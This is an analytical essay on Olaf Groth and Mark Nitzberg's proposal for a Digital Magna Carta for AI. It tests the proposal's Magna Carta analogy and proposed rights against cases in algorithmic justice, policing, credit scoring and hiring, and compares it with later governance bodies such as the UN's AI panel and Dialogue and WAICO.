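# Olaf Groth's Proposal for a Digital Magna Carta for Artificial Intelligence

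## What Groth proposed and why Magna Carta was the model

The Digital Magna Carta is a proposed international charter of rights and responsibilities for artificial intelligence (AI). The strategy scholar Olaf Groth and the computer scientist Mark Nitzberg developed the idea in a handful of articles and a book between 2017 and 2019. They wanted governments, companies, researchers and civil society to negotiate the charter in a new assembly, the Cambrian Congress. The proposed charter is named after Magna Carta, the Great Charter of 1215, in which King John of England accepted written limits on royal power. The articles contain a case for writing the new charter, its aims, a rough plan for drafting it and a list of questions for the negotiators, but no draft clauses.

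When the idea first appeared, Groth was a professor at Hult International Business School and chief executive of Cambrian, an advisory firm on technology and the world economy. Nitzberg was chief scientist at Cambrian and executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Mark Esposito, a business economist and co-founder of the AI company Nexus FrontierTech, co-wrote the early articles. The economics reporter Dan Zehr worked on the book.

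### The texts, 2017 to 2019

Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2017) published the first version on 30 August 2017 on the blog of the Drucker Forum, a management conference. *A Magna Carta for Inclusivity and Fairness in the Global AI Economy* called for a "multi-stakeholder charter of rights" that companies, researchers and civil society would write with governments. The three authors had adapted the piece from a book they were still writing. In September the World Economic Forum republished it almost word for word as *To live in harmony with AI we must create a modern Magna Carta*.

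That December, the same three writers developed one part of the argument further in the online magazine Quartz. In *AI isn't just compromising our privacy*, Nitzberg, Groth and Esposito (2017) argued that people give up choice, more than privacy, for convenience. The article does not mention a charter, but it contains their most detailed account of the harm a charter would have to prevent.

The fullest statement of the proposal is *Rules for Robots*, by Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito, published in *International Reports*, the journal of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. It adopts the phrase "digital Magna Carta" and adds a permanent institution to accompany the charter and nine questions for the two to address. The article has no printed date but probably appeared in early 2018. It mentions a Berkeley workshop "last November" and a "recently" created AI ministry in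 the United Arab Emirates, which dates from October 2017. The same issue, titled *The Digital Future*, also covers the fall of Kirkuk in that month.

They also wrote a shorter version for the United Nations University, *A New Charter of Rights for the Global AI Revolution*. It keeps the institution but leaves out King John. The argument works unchanged without him because it used Magna Carta only as a memorable precedent.

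Groth and Nitzberg's *Solomon's Code* (2018) followed on 6 November, with the charter in the last chapter. The evidence for that chapter's contents is second-hand. Publishers Weekly's review, *Solomon's Code* (2018), described a closing proposal for a charter that would draw on cultures around the world, and called it "a noble, if perhaps overly idealistic goal". According to a reader's blog summary with page references, *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg* (2019), about a third of the book deals with the geopolitics that would make agreement hard, and the last chapter looks for lessons in earlier treaties, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Groth went on making the case in interviews in 2019, by which time he was focusing more on the companies that own the technology.

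### From machine decisions to a charter

The argument begins with small tasks that people delegate to AI. AI systems choose the news people read and adjust the prices they see. Car makers and insurers collect driving data in return for better navigation. People accept this because it is convenient.

In the Quartz article, Nitzberg and colleagues explain how convenience could turn into a loss of freedom. Recommendation systems sort people into clusters with similar recorded behaviour. Someone who watches 1930s films, enjoys swing dancing, has nearly paid off a mortgage and buys deluxe birdseed may end up in a cluster of retired baby boomers. Cruise lines begin to advertise to that person, and coupons from a clothing chain stop arriving. The person never turned the coupons down and has no way of noticing that they have stopped. Systems that predict preferences only from past behaviour also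 keep offering people more of what they have already done, and they have no data on beliefs a person has only just formed. Groth and colleagues give the example of an animal lover who would want a self-driving car to swerve for an animal, at some risk to the passenger, but who might want something different after having children.

All of this is plausible, but the three writers offer examples rather than measurements. They cite no study of whether such systems narrow the range of films or opinions people encounter, and they concede that no printed catalogue could match Amazon's selection.

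Power also shifts to whoever holds the data, because they learn things about people that those people do not know in return. *Rules for Robots* gives the example of Scientific Revenue, a start-up that helped game developers estimate each player's sensitivity to price and set individual prices. Groth and colleagues admit that market traders have always sized up their customers, but software does it on a far larger scale and out of sight. They also imagine a health-care system that hospitals, insurers and technology firms have built together, and ask whether it would put the patient or the financial return first.

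People then lose their say because they can neither see the grounds for a decision nor contest it. The main example is criminal justice, where courts in Wisconsin and Florida used risk scores that judges could not explain. Groth and colleagues attribute this to how neural networks work. But in the best-known Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the obstacle was that the company selling the scoring tool COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The difference matters because a legislature can order a company to disclose a formula, whereas nobody may be able to explain a neural network fully.

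In the final step of the argument, Groth and his co-authors claim that the public will not trust AI enough to gain the benefits they expected from it, such as better teaching and help in preventing famines, unless rights come first. On this reasoning, even the companies should want a charter. This is hard to reconcile with the opening step, in which people willingly hand over their decisions without a charter. If convenience is enough to win users, companies have little reason to bargain. The best evidence in *Rules for Robots* that convenience is not enough is a Barbie doll that sent recordings of children's play to the servers of its maker, Mattel. Groth and colleagues report that the doll is no longer on the market and take this as a sign that customers would not tolerate the intrusion, but one toy is weak evidence for a general claim about trust.

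Professional bodies and industry groups were already writing principles for AI. Groth and colleagues argue that a new charter was still needed because none of those efforts was truly global or brought together the right mix of participants.

### What happened in 1215

In Groth and colleagues' account, King John came back from France to face angry barons in January 1215. He and the Archbishop of Canterbury then "brought 25 rebellious barons together" to negotiate, and by June they had a charter that limited taxes, opened up royal decision-making and gave even serfs some rights.

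King John had lost an expensive war in France, and many of the barons who rebelled against him owed the Crown money. The Independent Media Institute's *How Elite Infighting Made the Magna Carta* (2024) repeats a description of the revolt as the "rebellion of the king's debtors". The rebels seized London in May. In June they met John at Runnymede, a meadow by the Thames. The ground there was too wet for either side's cavalry to attack, as Griffith-Jones points out in *London's Temple and the Road to the Rule of Law* (2016). The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Magna Carta, Rights and the Rule of Law* describes Magna Carta as a peace treaty that the barons forced on a defeated king.

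Clause 61 of Magna Carta told the barons to elect twenty-five of their number to enforce the agreement, not to negotiate it. If the king broke a term, four of them would take the complaint to him. If he did nothing for forty days, the whole group could seize his castles and lands until he put matters right. Groth and his co-authors turned this enforcement committee into a negotiating team, and so dropped the one part of their model that dealt with a ruler who breaks his word.

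It was also the part that failed first. John appealed to Pope Innocent III, who annulled the charter on 24 August 1215, about ten weeks after Runnymede, declaring it "null and void of all validity", as quoted by the anniversary website Magna Carta 800th. War resumed, and John died in October 1216. The regents for his young son, Henry III, reissued the charter without clause 61 or the clause requiring common counsel for new taxes. Henry's 1225 version lasted.

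The articles also oversimplify the charter's later influence. Groth and colleagues write that it set the stage for "the Enlightenment, the Renaissance and democracy", but the Renaissance began in Italian cities in the fourteenth century and owed nothing to a quarrel over English feudal dues. The charter did influence constitutional government, but indirectly, through seventeenth-century lawyers such as Edward Coke, who used the old text against the Stuart kings. One illustration in the essay collection *Magna Carta* shows the radical John Lilburne reading aloud from Coke's *Institutes* while on trial for treason.

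Another objection is that the charter served the nobles who had extracted it. Its most famous promise, that the king would imprison or dispossess no one without lawful judgment, covered only the "free man", and much of the English peasantry was unfree. Other clauses were narrower still. The Oregon State Bar lists one that ordered the removal of fish-weirs from the Thames and the Medway, and others that set standard measures for wine and ale. Groth and his co-authors anticipated this objection. In 2017 they called Magna Carta "an imperfect document, teeming with special-interest provisions", and in *Rules for Robots* they specified that its rights were for the aristocrats.

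They argue that a flawed settlement can still become a turning point, and history partly supports them. The University of Minnesota Law Library notes that Magna Carta applied beyond the lords and set lasting precedents. But that took centuries, and it depended on English courts and a Parliament where people could invoke the text. An international charter for AI would start with neither. The companies and states best able to send expert negotiators would also be tempted, as the barons were, to protect their own interests, because the charter would have to limit their power.

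### Who is the king?

In their 2017 articles, Groth and colleagues cast the machine as the king, describing a struggle between human beings and "the new potentate – the intelligent machine". This does not work as a basis for a charter. The recommendation engines and risk scores they discuss cannot swear an oath or lose castles for breaking it, as King John could. Organisations chose to build these systems and profit from their use. Groth and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they ask whether companies will design AI to favour their shareholders.

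By the time of the book, the companies had become the main focus. According to the blog summary, Groth and Nitzberg labelled Google, Facebook, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu the "Digital Barons", and in a 2019 interview Groth spoke of about ten digital barons. This better describes who holds power, but it confuses the parallel with Magna Carta. The barons of 1215 forced the king to accept the charter and took most of the gains. If technology companies are the barons, they would be likely to write the new charter, and ordinary users would be in roughly the same position as the serfs.

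Governments could also fill the king's role in the analogy. *Rules for Robots* discusses at length Zhima Credit, a Chinese scheme that scored individuals on their behaviour, and Groth and colleagues consider state control the gravest danger of such systems. The articles propose a single charter to limit state surveillance and impose duties on private companies, although these aims require quite different clauses.

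Whoever corresponds to the king in this comparison needs a reason to negotiate. The barons had an army and held London, while Groth and his co-authors relied on the argument from trust and the hope that the parties would deal in good faith. In his *Editorial of the issue "The Digital Future"*, Wahlers, their editor at the foundation, presented the article as a call for "binding rules". The book seems to have settled for something softer. According to the summary, Groth and Nitzberg discuss an institution with powers of verification and enforcement, but prefer a "new governance" model that would draw its legitimacy from wide inclusion and the quality of its norms.

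### Other digital Magna Cartas

Others had used the name before Groth. Admirers of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 called it a Magna Carta for all mankind, and in 2014 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called for an online Magna Carta. For Magna Carta's 800th anniversary in 2015, the British Library invited school pupils to propose clauses for a "Magna Carta for the digital age" and put them to a public vote. The winning clause would have barred companies from paying to control the web and governments from restricting the right to information on it. The project was an educational exercise about the web and had no route into law, but it produced clauses, which Groth's articles do not.

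A closer parallel appeared in 2018. In *A Magna Carta for the digital age*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens, a member of the House of Lords committee on AI, wrote that "the new kings are big tech companies". An Italian version, Creatori di Futuro's *Una Magna Carta per l'era digitale*, also identifies the kings' subjects as the people whose personal data those companies collect and manipulate. The charter Giddens described came from the committee's report and had five elements. AI should serve the common good, operate intelligibly and fairly, and respect privacy. Schools should teach digital skills and how to judge online content critically. No AI system should ever have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

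Remedies were easier to find with companies in the role of the king. Giddens wanted governments to help break up the big firms' data monopoly and set up data trusts, which would share data ethically and include citizens' representatives. Parliament could pass the necessary laws, and European legislation was already on its way into British law. Beyond Britain, he proposed only a summit of political leaders and warned that international agreement would be difficult. Groth and Nitzberg, however, had chosen to start with international agreement.

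## The rights and protections the charter would guarantee

*Rules for Robots* ends with nine questions for the congress rather than draft clauses. The first eight show what Groth and colleagues wanted to protect, but the negotiators would decide how far each protection should go. The last is about a permanent institution.

### The eight questions

The list opens with agency and privacy. Groth and colleagues ask what part human choice should play in the use of AI, how to protect that choice and privacy, and how to balance both against "the needs of society". They then ask how to deal with "actors who decide against the use of AI applications", and suggest an opt-out. Such an actor could be a patient who wants a human doctor or a firm that would rather not automate, and a right written for one would do little to protect the other.

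The proposal raises the question of how far AI should support elections, the forming of opinions, education and upbringing, and how to prevent harmful uses. In an example from the version that the World Economic Forum republished in 2017, political operatives use AI to lure certain kinds of voters into chosen districts years before an election.

Groth and colleagues also ask how to counter the corruption or falsification of data sets, and discrimination within them. Even a data set that no one has tampered with can produce discriminatory results if it accurately records past discrimination.

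The question about limits is how far policy should define the "humane and nature-conform use and / or containment of AI". It is the vaguest of the eight and the one that could most easily lead to a ban. The remaining questions are how much weight to give social benefit when funding, developing and evaluating AI projects, how to build retraining into automation, and how AI itself could help the different stakeholders keep talking, which concerns a working method and protects nobody directly.

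The article's numbered questions do not cover transparency or recourse, though Groth and colleagues raise both earlier, when they ask whether AI will make decisions openly and how people could defend themselves. A charter based only on the numbered questions would leave out the protections that make the others usable, since nobody can contest a decision they do not know about.

Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2018) later cut the list to five questions in *AI & Global Governance*, dropping opting out, retraining, containment and any mention of privacy. They also reworded the question on social benefit to cover "social benefits versus the rights of the individual", so they at least acknowledge that the two can conflict.

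### Choice rather than privacy

The clusters described earlier help explain why Nitzberg and colleagues put choice ahead of privacy in the Quartz article. A recommendation system uses the behaviour of people it treats as similar to the user, as well as the user's own record. Someone who has disclosed very little can therefore still be placed in the cluster of retired baby boomers, and stronger control over their own data would not remove them from it.

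Clustering narrows what a person sees. In one example from Nitzberg and colleagues, a search for film noir brings up only part of the genre, depending on the device, and ranks it by what the viewer has watched before. Over the years, a person who changes career or religion keeps receiving offers that suited their old life. Nitzberg and colleagues accept that a single nudge of this kind may hardly matter, but they worry that such nudges add up and that people no longer imagine the options they have stopped seeing.

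A right to choose cannot simply be a right to see everything, because nobody can browse billions of products and somebody or something has to select. Groth and colleagues also welcome some steering, such as travel planning that takes carbon emissions into account, and even objective advice on choosing a partner. The workable distinction is between steering that people can see and refuse and steering that they cannot. A charter could apply it by letting people find out how a system has classified them, reset their profile or switch personalisation off. The articles themselves only ask whether machines will respect free will and the freedom to reinvent oneself.

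### Who holds the data

Groth took the argument about data and power further in a 2019 interview on the Tufts Now podcast *Tell Me More*, where he said he was equally worried about governments and about the large technology companies of the United States and China. He called data and AI potentially much more dangerous than the trade in nuclear or other physical arms, because harmless applications can turn into surveillance, outsiders cannot easily observe them, and code can reach a billion households at the push of a button.

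A right to data control would need inspectors to enforce it, and they could see what a company has inferred about its customers only if someone gave them access to its systems. The comparison between AI and nuclear arms is overdone, but this kind of inference is harder to observe than the movement of centrifuges, which inspectors can trace.

Consent would not be enough either, because nobody asks passers-by for permission to record them. *Rules for Robots* describes street cameras in Los Angeles that recorded the faces of people near a crime when it took place, so people with no part in the crime ended up in databases. They would need a right to learn that the record exists and to have it deleted. The eight questions mention privacy, but not who owns personal data, how long a holder may keep it or whether the holder may sell it.

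### Bail, policing and credit scores

Groth and colleagues use bail decisions, predictive policing and Chinese credit scoring to illustrate the need for transparency, recourse and non-discrimination, though some of these accounts have held up better than others.

The bail example was weak from the start. *State v. Loomis* involved a trade secret, and it concerned a prison sentence, not bail. Groth still spoke of neural-network-type technology setting bail in the 2019 interview. But *Loomis* does support the larger point. The defendant had recourse and took his case to Wisconsin's supreme court, but he lost without ever learning how the tool had weighed the information about him.

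Groth and colleagues described police in Los Angeles and New York using software to forecast crime and send officers in advance. Los Angeles has since given up two such systems. Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* says the city closed Operation LASER in 2019 after the police department's inspector general reported trouble isolating the software's effect. The inspector general had the same trouble with PredPol, which the department dropped in April 2020. The memo quoted in Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) attributed that decision to the city's finances, not to unfairness in the software.

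The best outside test of PredPol was possible only because reporters found its predictions in an unsecured cloud storage bucket. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions made for 38 police agencies over nearly three years and concluded that the software perpetuated bias. The company criticised the use of reports "found on the internet" but did not dispute that they were authentic. In New York, KQED reported, a court had to order the police to produce records on how they tested and used their predictive tools.

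The Markup (2021) cited research from the 1990s which found that sending extra officers to crime hot spots reduced crime without necessarily pushing it elsewhere. But it is hard to see what recourse would mean for the residents of a heavily patrolled street, because the software makes a forecast about a place and no individual receives a decision to appeal.

The Chinese example needs the most correction. Groth and colleagues wrote that China was developing a public "trust rating" for every citizen. They said a score of 300 on Sesame Credit, the Zhima Credit scheme mentioned earlier, could stop someone booking an international flight, and that participation would become compulsory by 2020. In *China's social credit score*, an analysis for the China research institute MERICS, Brussee finds that no such national score exists. Alibaba's Sesame Credit was only indirectly related to the state's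 social credit system, and the central bank denied the company a credit licence. Some cities did try scoring residents for littering or petitioning the government, but in 2019 the central authorities declared that scores could not be used to penalise citizens.

Groth told the Tufts interviewer that Chinese authorities had stopped millions of train journeys and flights by people with low scores. Those bans came from government blacklists, which are separate from the scoring schemes. China's plans for a unified rating now concern businesses. The law firm CMS describes an April 2026 plan for a single system to evaluate companies' credit status.

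But Brussee understates the severity of the surviving city schemes by comparing them to airline loyalty programmes. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, who did fieldwork from 2019 to 2022 in a city of one million people they call Meritown. Every adult there starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add or deduct points, 265 of them as punishments. People in the lowest of eight grades face police monitoring. About 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have such systems.

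Meritown is a hard case for the charter because it partly satisfies two of the demands. It has written rules, although some are vague, and residents can appeal their scores online. Yet about two-thirds of the political offences in its rules involve petitioning local government, which is legal. An appeal might correct a false entry, but it would not remove the rules against petitioning. To stop a system like this, a charter would have to specify what authorities may not score, and only the question about limits on use suggests such a limit.

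### Drug trials for algorithms

Transparency and recourse help people once a system is already affecting them, but Groth's most concrete proposal would apply earlier. In August 2019, Groth, Nitzberg and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in Wired, *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*. They wanted algorithms to face scrutiny similar to that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines.

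They were thinking mainly of news feeds. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), from the Berkeley centre that Nitzberg directed, summarises their claim that such feeds, together with bots that amplify targeted messages, had increased political radicalism. The feeds use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different choices and repeats those that bring the most reward, such as clicks. It can get more clicks by learning what a reader likes or by changing it. The Quartz article describes a different danger, in which systems hold people to their past selves. A test for manipulation would not detect a feed that narrowed readers by keeping their tastes fixed, so that would need a separate test.

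Under the proposal, developers would test an algorithm in simulation, then on a small group of users, before releasing it generally. The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a related case in *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), arguing that randomised trials would help separate causation from correlation. Such a trial could also test the claim about radicalism, which Groth and his co-authors treated as settled.

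The oversight body would combine a government agency's authority with the technical skill of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Its members would include psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers and economists. It would scrutinise code according to risk, much as the FDA is stricter with medicines than with food supplements, so most code would not receive close review.

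Five years later, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) drew on a meeting of experts to examine this model, which others, including the lawyer Andrew Tutt, had also proposed. Many participants decided there should not be an FDA for AI, "at least not in that exact form". A drug stays the same after approval, but developers keep updating an AI system and the data it receives keeps changing. Drug regulators and manufacturers also agree in advance on an end point, a measurable result such as lower blood pressure that will show whether a treatment works. There is no agreed way to measure "cognitive autonomy", which Groth and his co-authors wanted to protect.

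General-purpose models are even harder to test, because no tester can list everything people will do with them. The AI Now Institute thinks the drug model fits particular applications best. A news feed is such an application, which supports the 2019 proposal. But American courts may treat the selection of posts as editorial activity protected by the First Amendment, so a US regulator might not be allowed to control the news feeds that Groth and his co-authors targeted.

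Industry influence over regulators is another worry. The FDA got 65 per cent of its funding from fees paid by the companies it regulates, by one 2022 estimate. Critics of licensing such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue instead that prior approval would hold back innovation. Matching scrutiny to risk partly addresses this objection, but does nothing to keep a regulator independent.

The strongest argument for the model is that it makes the company prove its case before release, instead of leaving the public to find the harm afterwards. The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA made drug companies produce evidence about how their products worked, which they previously had little reason to gather.

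### A job applicant rejected by software

Groth and colleagues mostly approve of software that scores video interviews. They argue that HireVue's method is more objective than a human interviewer and could help minority candidates whom employers overlook. Their main concern is that an employer might end up with too uniform a workforce. They do not discuss what a rejected applicant could do about the decision.

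HireVue's software at first analysed faces as well as words. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's tools were unproven and prone to bias, and HireVue announced in January 2021 that it would stop using facial analysis (EPIC, 2021). The company said it had dropped the feature in March 2020 because better language analysis meant the visual part no longer added much, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*.

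Language analysis can go wrong too. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the tax-software company Intuit for five seasons and received a bonus every year. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion in 2024. Intuit required a HireVue video interview and, the complaint alleges, failed to provide the human captioning she asked for. It then turned her down, with feedback that she should "practice active listening". The complaint describes software that transcribes speech, interprets the text and scores the answers. It cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

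A right to transparency would have let D.K. ask whether software had scored her, and see the transcript and the score. Those records would have been central to the dispute, because the complaint alleges only that the system was "likely" to misread her speech. Data control would have let her correct the transcript, get a copy of the recording and limit how the vendor used it afterwards.

Agency would mean being able to ask for a human interviewer. D.K. was afraid that asking Intuit to waive the HireVue interview would hurt her chances, so an opt-out would help only if employers could not penalize applicants for using it. Groth and colleagues do not say whether their opt-out would include that protection.

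Non-discrimination would entitle a job applicant to know whether interview software made more mistakes with deaf applicants or with Native American speakers of English. One applicant cannot work this out from a single interview. Measuring it requires a record of which applicants are deaf or Native American, which many of them would prefer an employer not to know. Their privacy then conflicts with society's interest in fair hiring. The first of the proposal's eight questions concerns this balance but includes no rule for striking it. Trials before release would ease the conflict, because deaf volunteers could test the software before anyone's job depended on it.

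The articles give the least detail about recourse. They do not specify whether the employer, the software company, a regulator or a court would hear the appeal, or who would pay if it succeeded. The ACLU had to use existing Colorado and federal law, and it offered three separate arguments for why those laws covered HireVue as well as Intuit. Correcting a transcript helps an applicant little after someone else has been hired, but the articles do not specify whether the remedy would instead be a new interview, the job itself, compensation, or an order to stop using the software.

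D.K. and both companies were in the United States, under the same federal employment law. An international charter should matter most when a dispute crosses borders, but the articles do not specify where D.K. could have taken her complaint if she and the two companies had each been in a different country.

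## The congress that would write the charter, and the bodies that exist today

Groth and colleagues left questions like these to the congress that would negotiate the charter.

### The efforts under way by 2018

*Rules for Robots* mentions four of these groups. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, had drawn up a code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, had published the Asilomar Principles. The Partnership on AI, an industry consortium whose members included Google, Microsoft, Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union, was preparing guidelines. The World Economic Forum had just opened a technology centre in San Francisco with a programme on AI.

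Groth and colleagues dismiss all four in one sentence, saying that none had a global approach that could handle different values and definitions of ethics, and none had the right mix of participants. The second criticism fits some of the groups better than others. The Partnership on AI already brought companies and civil society together, but it had no governments as members, and Groth and colleagues note that the companies were partly hoping to head off restrictive laws by regulating themselves. A charter meant to limit state surveillance as well as corporate power would need states to take part.

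### A think tank and an assembly

*Rules for Robots* proposes an institution with a central team that would track and analyse AI developments around the world, as a think tank does, and public plenary sessions to discuss them. Governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations would take part in the sessions, and the rules they agreed on would have to promote innovation and equity. The institution could be independent or come under the United Nations.

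Participants could attend online or in person, to keep costs down and the discussion moving. The staff would need to match the technical knowledge of companies and research laboratories. Groth and colleagues admit that this would be hard because internet companies pay AI specialists several million dollars a year, but they do not suggest who would fund it.

They reject the Bretton Woods institutions, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, as a model. They argue that these bodies could not offer such cheap and rapid participation, or give China, India, Russia and Nigeria a "formative voice". But a country's voice in an assembly depends largely on the voting rule. The IMF ties votes mainly to the size of a country's economy, and the articles offer no alternative. If the congress decided by consensus, any government could block a limit on its own surveillance. If every participant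 had one vote, the result would depend on how many companies and charities the organisers invited.

The articles do not explain how states would ratify the charter or what would happen to a party that broke it. The order of events is also unclear, because the congress would negotiate the charter, but the charter would establish the institution that holds the congress. A founding conference could solve this, as it has for many treaties, but someone with enough standing would have to call it.

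Groth recommended "a multi-stakeholder forum, a Cambrian Congress" on the Tufts Now podcast in 2019, but added little about procedure. He did describe a need to examine what happens in every layer of a company's software. The US Congress and the European Parliament had recently questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, and Groth concluded that political institutions were badly equipped to do this work. Wide inclusion and good norms, which the book favors over powers of enforcement, would not give outside examiners access to that software.

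### The congress planned for Prague

The closest match to the Cambrian Congress, in both name and membership, was the International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (ICGAI). Its conveners were the World Technology Network, which gives awards for innovation, and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs in New York. Jim Clark, the network's founder, recounted the congress's history in the Carnegie Council transcript *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021). He and the ethicist Wendell Wallach began working on it together in 2018 and held planning meetings during the UN General Assembly that year and the next. Experts then met in Delhi, London and Stanford. GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) describes another workshop in Brussels that February.

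All this was preparation for a meeting at the National Museum in Prague from 16 to 18 April 2020. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* announced that up to 450 people would take part, including politicians and leading scientists. The pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the meeting six weeks before it was due to open. They rescheduled it for May 2021, according to the World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (ICGAI)*, but it did not take place then either.

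The organisers held two online sessions instead, in March and April 2021. The chair, Michael Møller, opened the second by calling it "the second of two so far", as recorded in Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021). No third session was held, and ICGAI's *Events* lists only those two and no future ones. The organisers now describe the initiative as having run from 2018 to 2021.

The pandemic prevented the delegates from meeting in Prague, but they would not have written a charter there anyway. Wallach told the first online session that the organisers had "no illusion of legislative authority" when they chose the word "Congress". ICGAI also thought any new international mechanism was unlikely to have enforcement powers at first. ICGAI's main product was a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI, which would have helped existing initiatives to cooperate. The proposal came out of the Stanford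 workshop, which brought together 20 to 25 experts, including some from governments, Microsoft and Google. Wallach said its ideas also fed into the UN's plans for a multi-stakeholder advisory body on AI, which ICGAI then supported.

Wallach also complained of "patronizing inclusivity", in which the powerful choose who will speak for everyone else, a problem that Groth and colleagues pass over. An assembly that invites "civil society" has to decide which organisations count, and whoever chooses them gains a good deal of control over the outcome. Wallach mentioned proposals for stakeholder groups to elect their own representatives. That would be fairer, although someone would still have to define the groups and share out the seats.

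### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

The UN has since created two bodies that resemble the two halves of Groth's institution. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 experts for the panel. The Assembly had confirmed them by February 2026, as he announced in the session recorded in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

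The panel does the think-tank work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its first report, which covers subjects from the economy to child safety. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A congress that gave every country an equal voice would therefore be trying to regulate an industry located mostly in the United States and China.

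Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Groth and colleagues would have put the analysts and the negotiators in one institution. Keeping them apart makes it easier for rival governments to accept the same facts, but it also means no one has to respond when the panel identifies a danger.

The Dialogue resembles Groth's congress. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN member states, companies, academics and civil society groups. The organisers had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is good evidence that Groth was right to insist on a mixed assembly, since governments meeting alone would probably have set a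 different agenda.

But the participants were not negotiating a charter. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) writes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty on AI. The United States, which has most of the computing power, took part only at working level. Neither body is permanent. The panel's mandate lasts three years, and the Dialogue's covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

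Tanner and colleagues also report a private discussion among policy experts later that July. Some thought Geneva had given governments in poorer countries their first real chance to shape global AI policy, while others found the debate abstract.

Guterres had called in February for something very close to the charter's transparency and recourse: "People must understand how decisions are made, challenge them, and get answers." Neither UN body can order a company to provide any of this, so a rejected job applicant would still have to rely on national law.

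### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier.

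More countries signed over the following weeks. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily (2026) published. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify, and preparations for full operation were continuing. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

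The founders settled many of the practical matters that Groth and colleagues left open. Magliveras describes a Secretariat and a Council of member states that makes the decisions. Two-thirds of the members must be present, and they try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. If all 38 countries joined but only the minimum of 26 attended and voted, 18 could pass a decision. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and can leave with a year's notice.

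WAICO's tasks, however, have little to do with a charter of rights. The organisation will match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help them build their own capacity, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It will deal only with civilian AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists would give an individual a right against a company or a government, or allow inspectors to examine an AI system. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but its members have not yet done so.

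WAICO is also an organisation of states. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the Council can grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Companies and individuals can give money if the Council approves, but the agreement does not offer them seats. The Council can also set up working groups, which might include outsiders. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres said at the opening conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", whereas Groth and colleagues wanted non-state participants to have seats as well.

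A post on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog sets out a stronger organisation under the same name. It could harmonise safety standards and monitor members' compliance, and experts and civil society would take part alongside governments. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. This version would be much closer to what Groth and colleagues had in mind, although governments would still make the decisions.

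### The warning about rival clubs

Groth and colleagues warned that without an open congress there could be "parallel institutions in which countries organise themselves into clubs". They gave the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as an example, but it was a poor one, because Britain, Germany and India had all joined.

WAICO fits the warning better. SESEC's list of 37 members includes neither the United States nor any European Union country. Of the four countries that Groth and colleagues wanted to bring in, China and Russia are members, but India and Nigeria are not. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, and three more African countries soon followed. Some experts in the July discussion understated African participation when they said that few African countries had signed.

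The United States launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI technology and rare earths. It is based on a non-binding declaration, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Several of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues quote anonymously feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

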